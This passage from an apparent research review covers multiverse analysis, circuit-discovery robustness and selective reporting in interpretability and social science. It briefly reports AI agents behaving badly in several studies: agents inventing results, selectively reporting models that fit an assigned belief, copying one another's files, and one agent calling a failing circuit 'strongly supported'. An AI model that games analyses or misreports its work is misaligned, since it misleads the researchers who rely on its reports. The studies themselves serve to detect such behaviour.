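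Dropping the 10-edge circuits would not change the conclusion for this task. Of the 5,069 specifications left, at most 61% would give "early, distributed", still short of 80%. Admitting only circuits of 500 edges or more would probably lift the share above 80%, but most of that agreement would be uninteresting because it would come from circuits so large that random edges give the same statement.

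Near-chance circuits also weaken the study's reply to its main objection. Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different edges do much the same job. If that holds here, the flip rate might only record which of many equivalent circuits a search happened to pick. Mahale answers with a measure of whether two circuits are right on the same prompts. They agree on 60.3% of prompts, and Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

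κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the circuits are right, they would agree 59.7% of the time by chance. So κ = (0.603 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597) = 0.015, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the value expected for unrelated circuits. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

At the smallest sizes, a kappa near zero is almost automatic. If a circuit is right 51% of the time, whether it gets a given prompt right is nearly a coin toss, and two series of coin tosses don't correlate. Mahale points out that kappa stays below 0.05 at every size, including the largest, where accuracy reaches 95%. But at that accuracy, kappa depends on a few errors. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts and fail on different ones. Both are right on the same 90 prompts, so they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement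 is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, which makes kappa slightly negative. The circuits may still share a mechanism and fail on different prompts because each specification replaces the rest of the model with something different.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 while penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit gives the right answer on every prompt when all edges outside it are set to zero. Kappa is undefined for this pair because observed and chance agreement are both 100%. Two circuits can therefore overlap as little as Mahale's median and still perform equally well.

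The two circuits may not share a mechanism, and the intact model may not use either of them. A search that optimises thousands of edges at once may find routes that the model hardly relies on. The second circuit works alone, but it did not take over when Chen and colleagues removed the first from the full model. Accuracy fell to 46%, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges were still in place.

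Makou and colleagues and Mahale may disagree because they tested different circuits. In models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit Makou and colleagues tested kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own prompts. They searched mainly with ACDC, and had found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size mostly failed in larger models. Mahale used only search methods from the EAP family. A fair test would include only circuits that do the task well, and would compare a graded score, such as the logit difference on each prompt, instead of right and wrong answers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* shows the advantage of graded scores on an arithmetic task that GPT-2 small always gets wrong. Accuracy could not fall below zero, but ablating single heads still changed the log-probability of the right answer substantially and repeatably.

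All of Mahale's numbers come from one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches and success criteria fixed in advance, was ready to run in August, but Mahale appears not to have published results as of early December 2026.

### Keeping the edges that survive every setting

A researcher can report only the parts on which the specifications agree, instead of measuring the disagreement. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the model's MLP blocks. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with two thresholds, one for features and one for edges.

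CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B different settings and gives each edge e a stability score:

s(e) = (number of settings in which e survives) / B

Edges with s(e) = 1 form the consensus circuit. Edges with 0.5 ≤ s(e) < 1 are "contingent" alternatives that may be worth reporting, and CIRCUS treats the rest as noise.

Nested settings add nothing to a consensus. If each setting is stricter than the one before on both thresholds, every edge that survives the strictest setting also survives the others, so the consensus is identical to the strictest circuit. Parekh found this with three nested settings on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Crossing the thresholds avoids the problem, because one setting then keeps few features but many of their edges, while another keeps many features but few of their edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

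The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the settings and kept about 81% of the total influence in the Gemma graphs. With nine settings, the consensus kept more influence than a random selection of edges from the union on 37 of 50 prompts, but with five settings it did so on only 20 of 50.

Influence is a property of the graph, so Parekh also tested whether the consensus affects the model's output. On 20 prompts, Parekh inserted the consensus features' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen features and 1.6 for features with similar influence. Inserting every feature in the union gave a shift of 34.2, so the consensus produced 57% of the union's effect.

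This is good evidence that the features matter, but it may not show that the consensus helped to find them. Parekh's appendix gives the same gap of 17.8 between consensus and similar features (19.4 − 1.6) in a set of analyses with three settings. If those are the three nested settings, the tested circuit is the one from the strictest setting, and an ordinary analysis with that setting would have produced the same result.

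CIRCUS also covers only the pruning thresholds. In Mahale's grid, which concerned a different kind of circuit, fixing the threshold removed only 2.5 of 73.2 points. Where a model has interchangeable routes, requiring unanimity can drop them all, which is probably why the edges common to all word frequencies recovered so little accuracy in Makou and colleagues' largest model.

### Guaranteeing stability when the data change

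Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply a similar vote to the dataset and add a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example with probability p, run a standard circuit search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the final circuit. The result holds for up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

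r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from the fact that an edit to one example has no effect on runs that delete that example. With r edits, a run deletes all the edited examples with probability pʳ, so the edits can change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the runs. A component that appeared in more than τ of the runs will still appear in more than τ − (1 − pʳ) of them. That share is at least one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, and solving for r gives the formula.

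With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default for image models, log(0.55)/log(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five edits at the same τ requires p of about 0.89, which leaves only 11% of the data for each search, so strong guarantees need large datasets.

Anani and colleagues state that a certified component keeps its status after the edits. The argument above supports the slightly weaker claim that most runs stay on the same side. Suppose a search includes a component whenever at least one of six particular examples is present. With p = 0.6, that happens in 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95.3% of runs, just enough for certification. Removing one of the six examples lowers this to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92.2%, so the method would abstain and the certified circuit would change, even though most runs still include the component.

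Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the underlying search in GPT-2 small. Their certified IOI circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. For Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4% of the edges. For these language tasks, they tuned p and τ separately and reported the best setting, which may explain some of the advantage.

The guarantee covers only changes in the data, with the ablation method, metric and underlying search held fixed. In Mahale's grid, varying those choices changed the statement far more often than varying the prompts did. Two analysts could each certify an IOI circuit, one using mean ablation and the other resampling, and still report different statements.

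## How well full reporting guards against selective reporting

A team could certify a circuit under each of several ablation methods and publish only the one that suits its argument. The published certificate would be valid, but readers would never learn about the other circuits. This kind of selection is possible only when defensible analyses disagree and readers cannot see the ones left out. A multiverse analysis shows readers the results that would otherwise be left out, as long as the researcher lists the options fairly and publishes the analysis whatever the outcome.

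### How much analysts disagree

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts answer the same question with the same data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) is the best-known example. In it, 29 teams tested whether football players with darker skin are more likely to get red cards. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The modal share, the proportion of teams that reached the most common conclusion, is 69%. The flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen teams disagree, is 2 × 20 × 9/(29 × 28) = 44%.

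In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) re-analysed the referee data and attributed much of the disagreement to an unclear research question. An unclear question can produce different results without selective reporting, but it also makes selection easier, because researchers can choose whichever interpretation gives the answer they prefer.

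*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is a much larger study, in which at least five analysts independently tested one claim from each of 100 papers on the original data. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, gives totals of 457 analysts and 504 re-analyses. Only 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes did. In 74% of re-analyses the analyst agreed with the original paper, in 24% the analyst found no effect or could not tell, and in 2% the effect went the other way.

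Someone could therefore easily have exaggerated an effect or made it disappear through selective reporting, but reversing one would have been much harder. The Max Planck summary adds that experiments were more robust than observational studies. Interpretability may not share this advantage, even though researchers intervene on the model directly and need no control variables, because they still have to choose how to intervene and what to measure. Those choices changed many of the results in earlier sections.

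There may be no many-analyst study of an interpretability question yet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Peer review can therefore let a conflict through, but we can't estimate how often from this case, because Lan and colleagues chose it for its conflict.

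A real many-analyst study would also show which options researchers choose in practice. Mahale's 73.2% flip rate for the IOI circuit gives every option on the grid equal weight, but six of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared used resample ablation. If most analysts make similar choices, two of them would disagree less often than two specifications drawn from the grid. They could also all miss the same problem, which a many-analyst study would not reveal.

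### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

AI agents make such studies cheap, and they let researchers control what the analyst believes. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and three datasets, including the referee data. Every agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and had to decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. There were five versions of the prompt. One described the hypothesis as implausible, one was neutral, and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting results, and one of these openly encouraged it to try specifications until something worked.

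The share of agents that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last prompt than with the first, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. A separate AI auditor read the transcripts and excluded runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand, which narrowed the gap between prompts but did not eliminate it.

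Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone can be enough to cause selective reporting. They studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received one stating the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went along, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

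On immigration, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same survey data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes, the two groups still differed by 0.008.

The logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the final choice of a model to report widened the gap. In one case, two agents found nearly the same negative association. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the agent with pro-immigration views suspected a confounder and added controls. Either response would look reasonable in a paper, which is the situation Gelman and Loken described.

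The many rounds may also explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. Their agents could revise their work too, but did not have to try 100 models.

Miao and colleagues report that most of these analyses were sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 (86%), and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). But the reviewers judged a summary about as detailed as a published paper, not the code, and the human experts agreed with one another only weakly. The pass rates are therefore weaker evidence that the analyses were correct than that readers would accept them, which is what matters for selective reporting.

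The objection about differing questions also applies to the agents. On immigration, the most influential choice was whether to measure the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. A country can have many immigrants but few new arrivals. Using the number living there tended to produce negative conclusions, while using arrivals tended to produce positive ones, and agents with pro-immigration views used arrivals more often. Differing questions explain only part of the disagreement, though, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, and Bertran and colleagues had fixed it from the start.

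### Catching selection afterwards

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether a careful reader could detect selection from the published result. They studied counterfactual explanations, a simpler kind of explanation that tells somebody what would have changed a model's decision, for example "with €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". A decision usually has many valid counterfactual explanations, so a lender could show only those that don't mention gender.

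They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the provider's real criterion. The difficulty is that the provider can state a different criterion afterwards. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has been refused a loan. Two of the explanations are:

| Change needed | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
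| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The explanation involving gender is better if the criterion is making fewer changes, but if the provider claims to have used the rescaled distance, the other explanation is better. Both criteria are standard, and readers can't tell from the published explanation which one the provider had in mind.

Hinns and colleagues also ran the experiment on real data, with a provider who avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code and the stated criterion of fewest changes found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. In the first 100, 8 revealed the provider's selective reporting. If 8% of all cases do, a random sample of 10 will miss them 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

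Quality scores did not help either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the forbidden features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average and so looked better. Changing the random seed often affected the scores more than the cherry-picking did.

Circuit scores have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues found very different circuits for the Greater-Than task, and most had almost the same error, so a reader could not tell from the error which circuit a team had preferred, or why.

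Comparing a published result with other possible analyses is more promising. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

An m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might give on other data. In the invented example of one attention head, a paper reporting the largest of the 12 estimates, a 45% fall in performance, would have m = 2 × 1/12 = 0.17. None of the 12 results can have a lower m-value, and a set needs at least 40 specifications for any result to reach 0.05.

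Miao and colleagues used 4,392 specifications from their agents to judge 897 human analyses of immigration and welfare. If people had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant results.

This is consistent with selective reporting, but there are other explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and unusual methods can give unusual results. An analyst who avoids a common mistake will also get a low m-value. Like the modal share, the m-value depends on who drew up the set of analyses, though it did not depend much on the choice of AI: agents built on a different model agreed on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why a team chose its method, but it does not prove that the team selected the result.

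### Selecting the multiverse itself

Researchers can still report selectively when they publish a whole curve, because they choose which specifications to include. The teams that disagreed about teenagers and social media both published full curves, and their results depended largely on which options each team had listed.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how misleading a small selection of results can be. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and report that anchoring holds across model families. This would look like a robustness check, but Vaccaro calls it an "illusion of robustness".

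Honest researchers can also leave out an axis because they don't notice it. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions using a fixed list of choices, and about a third of 1,120 items matched nothing on it. At least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. The two versions of head ablation that intervened at different points in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

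The validity filter, the rule for which specifications are good enough to include, leaves more room for selective reporting. We can see how much from the 12 specifications for the claim that removing the attention head lowers performance by at least 10%.

| Filter | Specifications left | In favour of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| No zero ablation | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| No probability metric | 6 | 5 (83%) |
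| Neither | 4 | 3 (75%) |

There are published arguments against both zero ablation and the probability metric. A researcher who has seen the results can therefore pick whichever argument produces the majority they prefer and cite a respectable paper for it.

Filters can also do a lot of good. Without their auditor, Bertran and colleagues would have let in much worse work. It excluded 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral prompt or a stated belief, but 53% to 57% of runs by agents told to look for support. The safer course is to have someone judge each specification from its description before seeing its result, then publish the curve with and without the exclusions. Bertran and colleagues did publish their results both ways.

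Finally, a team can leave a whole curve out of the paper. The joint test for a specification curve has a false-positive rate of about 5%, but only for one planned curve. If a team makes independent curves for five attention heads that have no effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the test (1 − 0.95⁵). A paper that reports only that curve will look very thorough even though it omits the other four.

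### What pre-registering the grid adds

Pre-registration means fixing and time-stamping the analysis plan before seeing the results. Bell and Kampman pointed out that an ordinary plan commits the researcher to only one specification. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole multiverse instead: the models, the prompt wordings, the range of each setting, and the rule for combining the results. The researcher must then publish all of it, including results that go against the hypothesis. For a circuit, the researcher should also state in the plan which specifications count as valid and when two circuits support the same conclusion.

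Mahale fixed the limit for unstable statements in advance and had an abstract ready for either outcome, so there was little to gain from adjusting the limit or dropping the study. Still, Mahale found the large effect of circuit size only after seeing the results. Vaccaro's proposal allows discoveries like this if the researcher labels the extra analyses as exploratory.

Vaccaro notes that in research on people, pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if registration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways.

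Preregistration guards against selective reporting only if the results don't exist yet, and in interpretability they are easy to produce beforehand. A researcher can run the whole grid on GPT-2 small, remove the options that give unwelcome results, and register the rest the same day. Cost is hardly a deterrent, since one of the agents used by Miao and colleagues fitted 100 models for about $1.68.

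Some economists have concluded that registering such cheap experiments is pointless. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions anyone could try. Researchers who can run many versions cheaply may indeed be tempted to report only the best, but a time stamp does not remove that temptation. Vaccaro therefore also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. This rule helps those who want to be honest, but Vaccaro accepts that others can lie.

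In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a solution for studies that use language models to label data. The researcher registers the full procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterward, so the prompts can't be tuned to that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with a known answer. In one, a language model judged whether people had eaten less on the second of two ordinary days, and the share judged to have eaten less should be about 50%. They counted a setup as "hacked" if it gave at least 53%. Across 20 models and 11 setups, the next model failed to reproduce the false result in 72.7% of cases on this task and 73.9% on the other. In a registered test of their method, six of the seven setups that had produced a false result on the previous model failed to reproduce it on the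 new one.

The diet figure is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would fail a second test anyway. Still, weeding out lucky results is a large part of the purpose of a fresh test.

The idea needs some changes to work for circuits. A claim about GPT-2 small is about that model only, so it can't be tested on a later one, and a circuit may be missing from a newer model simply because that model works differently. Researchers could instead create new test material after they register, by training dictionaries with new seeds and asking an outsider to write new prompt templates. If the claim held up on both, it would be hard to explain by earlier tuning.

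### What other safeguards prevent

Several other proposals overlap with multiverse analysis, but they stop different kinds of error.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Choosing the prompts or metric to suit one's own method | Bias in the benchmark, and claims it does not cover |
| Hypothesis tests for circuits | Accepting a circuit because of one high score | Which circuit, metric and ablation to test |
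| Stating causal assumptions | Claiming more than the method can show | Reporting one result out of many |
| Re-running the code | Results that the code does not produce | Analyses missing from the code |
| Multiverse analysis | Hiding how far the result depends on listed choices | Choice of the list and filter, and unpublished curves |
| Pre-registration | Changing the plan after seeing the results | Runs made before registration |

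A benchmark such as *MIB* is probably the strongest protection when the claim is that one discovery method beats another, because everyone uses the same tasks and scoring and has much less to choose. But everyone also inherits the same bias, such as the advantage *MIB* gives to circuits found with corrupted prompts. The scores alone would not reveal this bias, however honestly they were reported. A benchmark also can't help much with a claim about a behaviour that nobody has studied before.

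Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024, before the large grids described in the previous section. They test whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is minimal. Lan and colleagues write the last condition roughly as

error(C without k) > error(C), for every component k in the circuit C

A circuit padded with useless heads would fail the test. But the error still depends on the metric and the data, so a researcher could try several versions of the test and report only the one the circuit passes. Running the tests across a multiverse of metrics and datasets would make this selective reporting harder.

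Lin and Liu focus on the wording of the claim. They want authors to say whether it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would be that it contains all the pathways for the task, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Such a list is useful because the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found bear directly on the second assumption.

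It would also make a multiverse easier to build, because each assumption is something researchers can vary. Of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit, three had a partial sensitivity analysis and seven had none. But authors could meet all five requirements and still report only their most favourable run.

Re-running the code can expose some selection directly. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 code repositories by human researchers. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, plus 51 others. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, though the system counted a check as failed if it failed in any of three runs.

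In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. It did not mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. In another, an agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" an IOI circuit whose score was −4.2% of the full model's. Someone reading only the reports would have missed the first problem. When the system could not run the code, its agreement with the human experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

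But code shows only what the researcher left in it. If a team tried 20 metrics and deleted 19, the code will still run with no sign of the others. Bertran and colleagues suggest a test for undocumented choices. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one team from the referee study and let them fill in the gaps. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had hardly mattered. The same test on a published circuit would show how much its methods section leaves open, even if the original team kept no record of its other attempts.

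## What it costs to run and read a multiverse

Running a multiverse takes computing time, building and checking the grid takes labour, and reading the results takes time and effort. The computing time depends more on which axes the specifications vary than on how many specifications there are.

### The price of a search

To measure the exact effect of one edge on one prompt, a researcher needs two forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), one with the edge intact and one with it patched. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts require

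2 × 32,491 × 1,000 ≈ 65 million forward passes

The intact run is the same for every edge, so storing it cuts the number of passes by about half. If a GPU handles a thousand short prompts a second, 65 million passes take 18 hours. At that rate, the 1,320 searches in *Explanation Multiplicity* would have taken 2.7 years.

Mahale avoided this with gradient-based methods. The simplest, EAP, scores all the edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. Mahale fixed the study's thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August, so the searches took less than a week.

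Gradient-based methods can save much less time than the number of passes suggests. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) searched for circuits of transcoder features with 2,000 prompts on one GPU. Gradient-based methods took about 24 hours, and removing features one at a time took about 200. ACDC is also slow because it works through a model's edges one at a time.

Some methods cannot run on larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) could run EAP-IG on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but a more demanding method, E-ACT, would not run on that model even with 80 GB of GPU memory. A multiverse for a large model may therefore contain only the less demanding approximations, which could all agree and still share an error.

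### Cheap axes and expensive ones

A researcher can reuse a finished search in several specifications. Mahale tested the results of each of the 1,320 searches with every combination of four metrics and three thresholds, which gave 15,840 specifications.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives timings that show how much this saves. In a model with a billion parameters, scoring all the MLP neurons at one token position took between 40 seconds and 2 minutes, and one test of necessity or sufficiency took 1 to 2 seconds. With 2 minutes per search and 2 seconds per test, a grid of Mahale's size would need

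- 1,320 × 2 minutes = 44 hours of searching
- 15,840 × 2 seconds = 8.8 hours of testing

If every specification needed its own search, the searching alone would take 528 hours.

| What changes | What the researcher must repeat | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning threshold | Selecting edges from existing scores | 0.19 seconds |
| Metric or ablation used to test a finished circuit | The test | 1–2 seconds |
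| Ablation, corrupted prompts or scoring method used in the search | The search and the test | 40 seconds to 200 hours |
| Prompt templates | Writing prompts, the search and the test | The same, plus labour |
| Dictionary seed or activation function | Usually training, then everything above | Up to hundreds of millions of tokens |

Parekh pruned one attribution graph under several settings and built the consensus circuit. This added 5.5% to the time taken to make the graph, so there is little excuse for reporting a single threshold.

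The compute needed to vary a choice depends on the stage at which it is varied. Miller and colleagues tried several ablation methods on a published circuit, which required only new tests, while Mahale varied the ablation during the search, which required new searches. Only new searches can show whether another researcher would have found the same circuit.

Training a dictionary can take far more compute than running a search. Ghosh and colleagues trained their reference dictionary on 500 million tokens, while 1,000 IOI prompts contain only about 15,000.

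Interpreting the results can also take more compute than finding them. Franco and colleagues needed about a minute of GPU time per prompt to trace circuits in Gemma-2 2B, or 50 hours for 3,000 prompts. They then used language models to describe and check the signals in three models, which took about five days on machines with four GPUs each, or at least 480 GPU-hours. Varying how the descriptions are written would require repeating much of that work.

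### Running fewer specifications

The design that uses the least compute starts from one specification and changes one choice at a time. In Mahale's grid, with its six working scoring methods, this takes 25 specifications instead of 15,840. But it misses interactions between choices, such as the large one between ablation and corrupted prompts.

Keeping every specification close to the original can also make a result look too robust. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, measured this in claims whose main estimate they had reproduced. When they re-ran the original specification with their own choice of significance test, it supported the claim in 81% of cases. The average share of specifications that supported the claim was 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed.

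A fractional design changes several choices together but runs only a balanced part of the grid. In the invented example of one attention head, suppose the researcher drops zero ablation, which leaves three axes with two options each and eight specifications. These four form a half-fraction:

| Ablation | Metric | Template | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Logit difference | A | 15% |
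| Mean | Probability | B | 5% |
| Resample | Logit difference | B | 6% |
| Resample | Probability | A | 4% |

Every pair of options from any two axes appears exactly once. Mean ablation averages 10% and resample ablation 5%, a difference of 5 points. The same calculation gives a difference of 6 points for the metric and 4 for the template. Running all eight specifications would have given 5, 7 and 5 points, so running half of them gives nearly the same answer.

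The half-fraction works here because the interactions are small. The template effect and the interaction between ablation and metric both come from comparing the first and fourth rows with the second and third, so these four results cannot separate them. A large interaction would look like an effect of the template. Larger fractions can separate the two but require more runs.

Random sampling suits large grids better. If a share p of specifications gives some statement, the standard error of its share in n random draws is

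√(p(1 − p)/n)

Mahale's modal share was 0.41. With 200 draws, the standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59/200) = 0.035, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.48. The whole interval is far below the 0.80 that the loosest version of the filing test requires. The size of the grid hardly matters, and 200 draws would give almost the same precision for a grid of a billion.

Only 48% of Mahale's specifications produced a circuit, so a researcher would need about 420 draws to get 200 statements, and those draws would be spread over about 360 different searches. Drawing 35 searches and running all 12 tests on each would yield about as many statements with a tenth of the searching, but statements from the same search may resemble one another. In the worst case, where they are always identical, the standard error rises to √(0.41 × 0.59/35) = 0.083.

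Sampling can also miss rare results. The least common of Mahale's nine statements came from 36 of 7,561 specifications, and about 38% of random samples of 200 would miss it. Estimates for parts of the grid are also less precise. With 50 statements per metric, the standard error for one metric's share is about 0.07, and each combination of ablation and corrupted prompt may have only a few statements.

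Very small samples can misrepresent the whole grid. *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse* ran 528 ways of processing recordings of brain activity, then compared samples of 26, which differed in how well they matched the full set. The sample chosen by active learning, which uses the results so far to decide what to run next, came closest to the full median. Short and colleagues describe related methods that predict the results of specifications nobody has run. These predictions need to be checked against some real runs, especially where choices interact.

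A researcher can also stop early. If the first 50 statements have a modal share of 0.41, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.55, so there is little point in continuing a test that requires 0.80. But a researcher who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the share looks high enough will pass too many unstable findings. Simmons and colleagues showed the same problem with adding participants after a nonsignificant result. The plan should state when the researcher will check and what result will end the study.

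### Agents that build the grid

Someone also has to list the options, judge them, write the code and find the mistakes. Gao and Xiao cite human replication teams that spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness. Gao and Xiao (2026, *When AI Analysts Disagree*) had AI agents do similar work in an earlier study of ten management-journal papers. Each paper took about three hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56.

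Their method divides the work so that no agent checks its own output. One agent reproduces the published estimate and another lists the possible choices. A third rates every option against Simonsohn and colleagues' conditions, selects the choices that seem to matter most, and fixes the statistical test before any agent estimates an alternative. Another agent writes the code, and a separate reviewer can block it until the errors are fixed.

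A pilot with 150 agents showed why agents need to be kept separate. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied one another's files. When the isolated agents later saw the five highest-rated reports, their results converged, mostly through imitation. Agents can also overlook whole methods. None of the 150 tried a method that 58% of teams had used in the human study the pilot was based on, though the agents' instructions may have steered them away from it.

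In the ten-paper study, the code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, along with about 40 other major problems. One agent had presented an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test, and another had built a placebo test that the real effect contaminated. Both tests would have given plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught the errors before a human did.

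The finance study applied a similar method to 324 papers and estimated 62,409 specifications, with a median of 192 per paper. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim, meaning that the estimate had the published sign and p was below 0.10. But the agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, and when they failed to reproduce one, a low share of supporting specifications may reflect how they reconstructed the data. They reproduced the main estimate for 15 of the 18 claims for which they had found the authors' data or code, and for 39% of the others. After all rounds of code review, at least one serious problem remained unresolved for 69 of the 324 papers (21%).

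*ForkSCOPE* works in the other direction, reading finished analyses to identify the choices they made. Charting 223 analyses of the football referee data took 2,273 model calls and cost $804. The system keeps its prompts fixed, stores every answer, links each choice to the code behind it, and sends doubtful cases to a person. Its display also hides which option produces which result, so that a reviewer can't favour the option that gives a convenient result.

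Repeated runs of the whole process on identical input found between about 281 and 317 choices. The choices that many analyses faced were stable across runs, but the rare ones were not. Human raters also found that some choices combined two separate decisions, such as which variable to include and how to transform it.

Much of this would apply to interpretability. Agents would seldom have to reconstruct data, because researchers often study public models and can generate prompts from templates. Agents could also test their code on cases with a known answer. A circuit that contains every edge should reproduce the full model exactly, and two implementations of the same ablation should agree. Comparing implementations would have exposed the two mismatched versions of head ablation in GPT-2 small. The auditing agent should choose both the metric and the random baseline before any results exist,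 since comparing circuits of different sizes can be misleading.

The low prices would be harder to match for circuit searches. The $56 pays for the agents, and the regressions cost little to run. If each circuit search took ten GPU-hours, a grid of 192 searches would add 1,920 GPU-hours, or $3,840 at $2 an hour. Agents also tend to use the options their software already offers. Mahale's grid left out optimal ablation because the library did not include it, and an agent that builds its list from the same library would leave it out too.

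### What readers do with many results

Few readers think of the missing analyses on their own. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with some statistical training what they would try next after reading an AI-generated analysis. Only six named a specific alternative variable or model.

In the main experiment, each participant worked on two questions, one about children and extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of monkeys. For one question they saw a single result, and for the other they saw three or nine results in a specification curve. They gave their best guess and a plausible range before and after. The researchers measured reliance on an extreme result as

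(final guess − first guess) / (displayed result − first guess)

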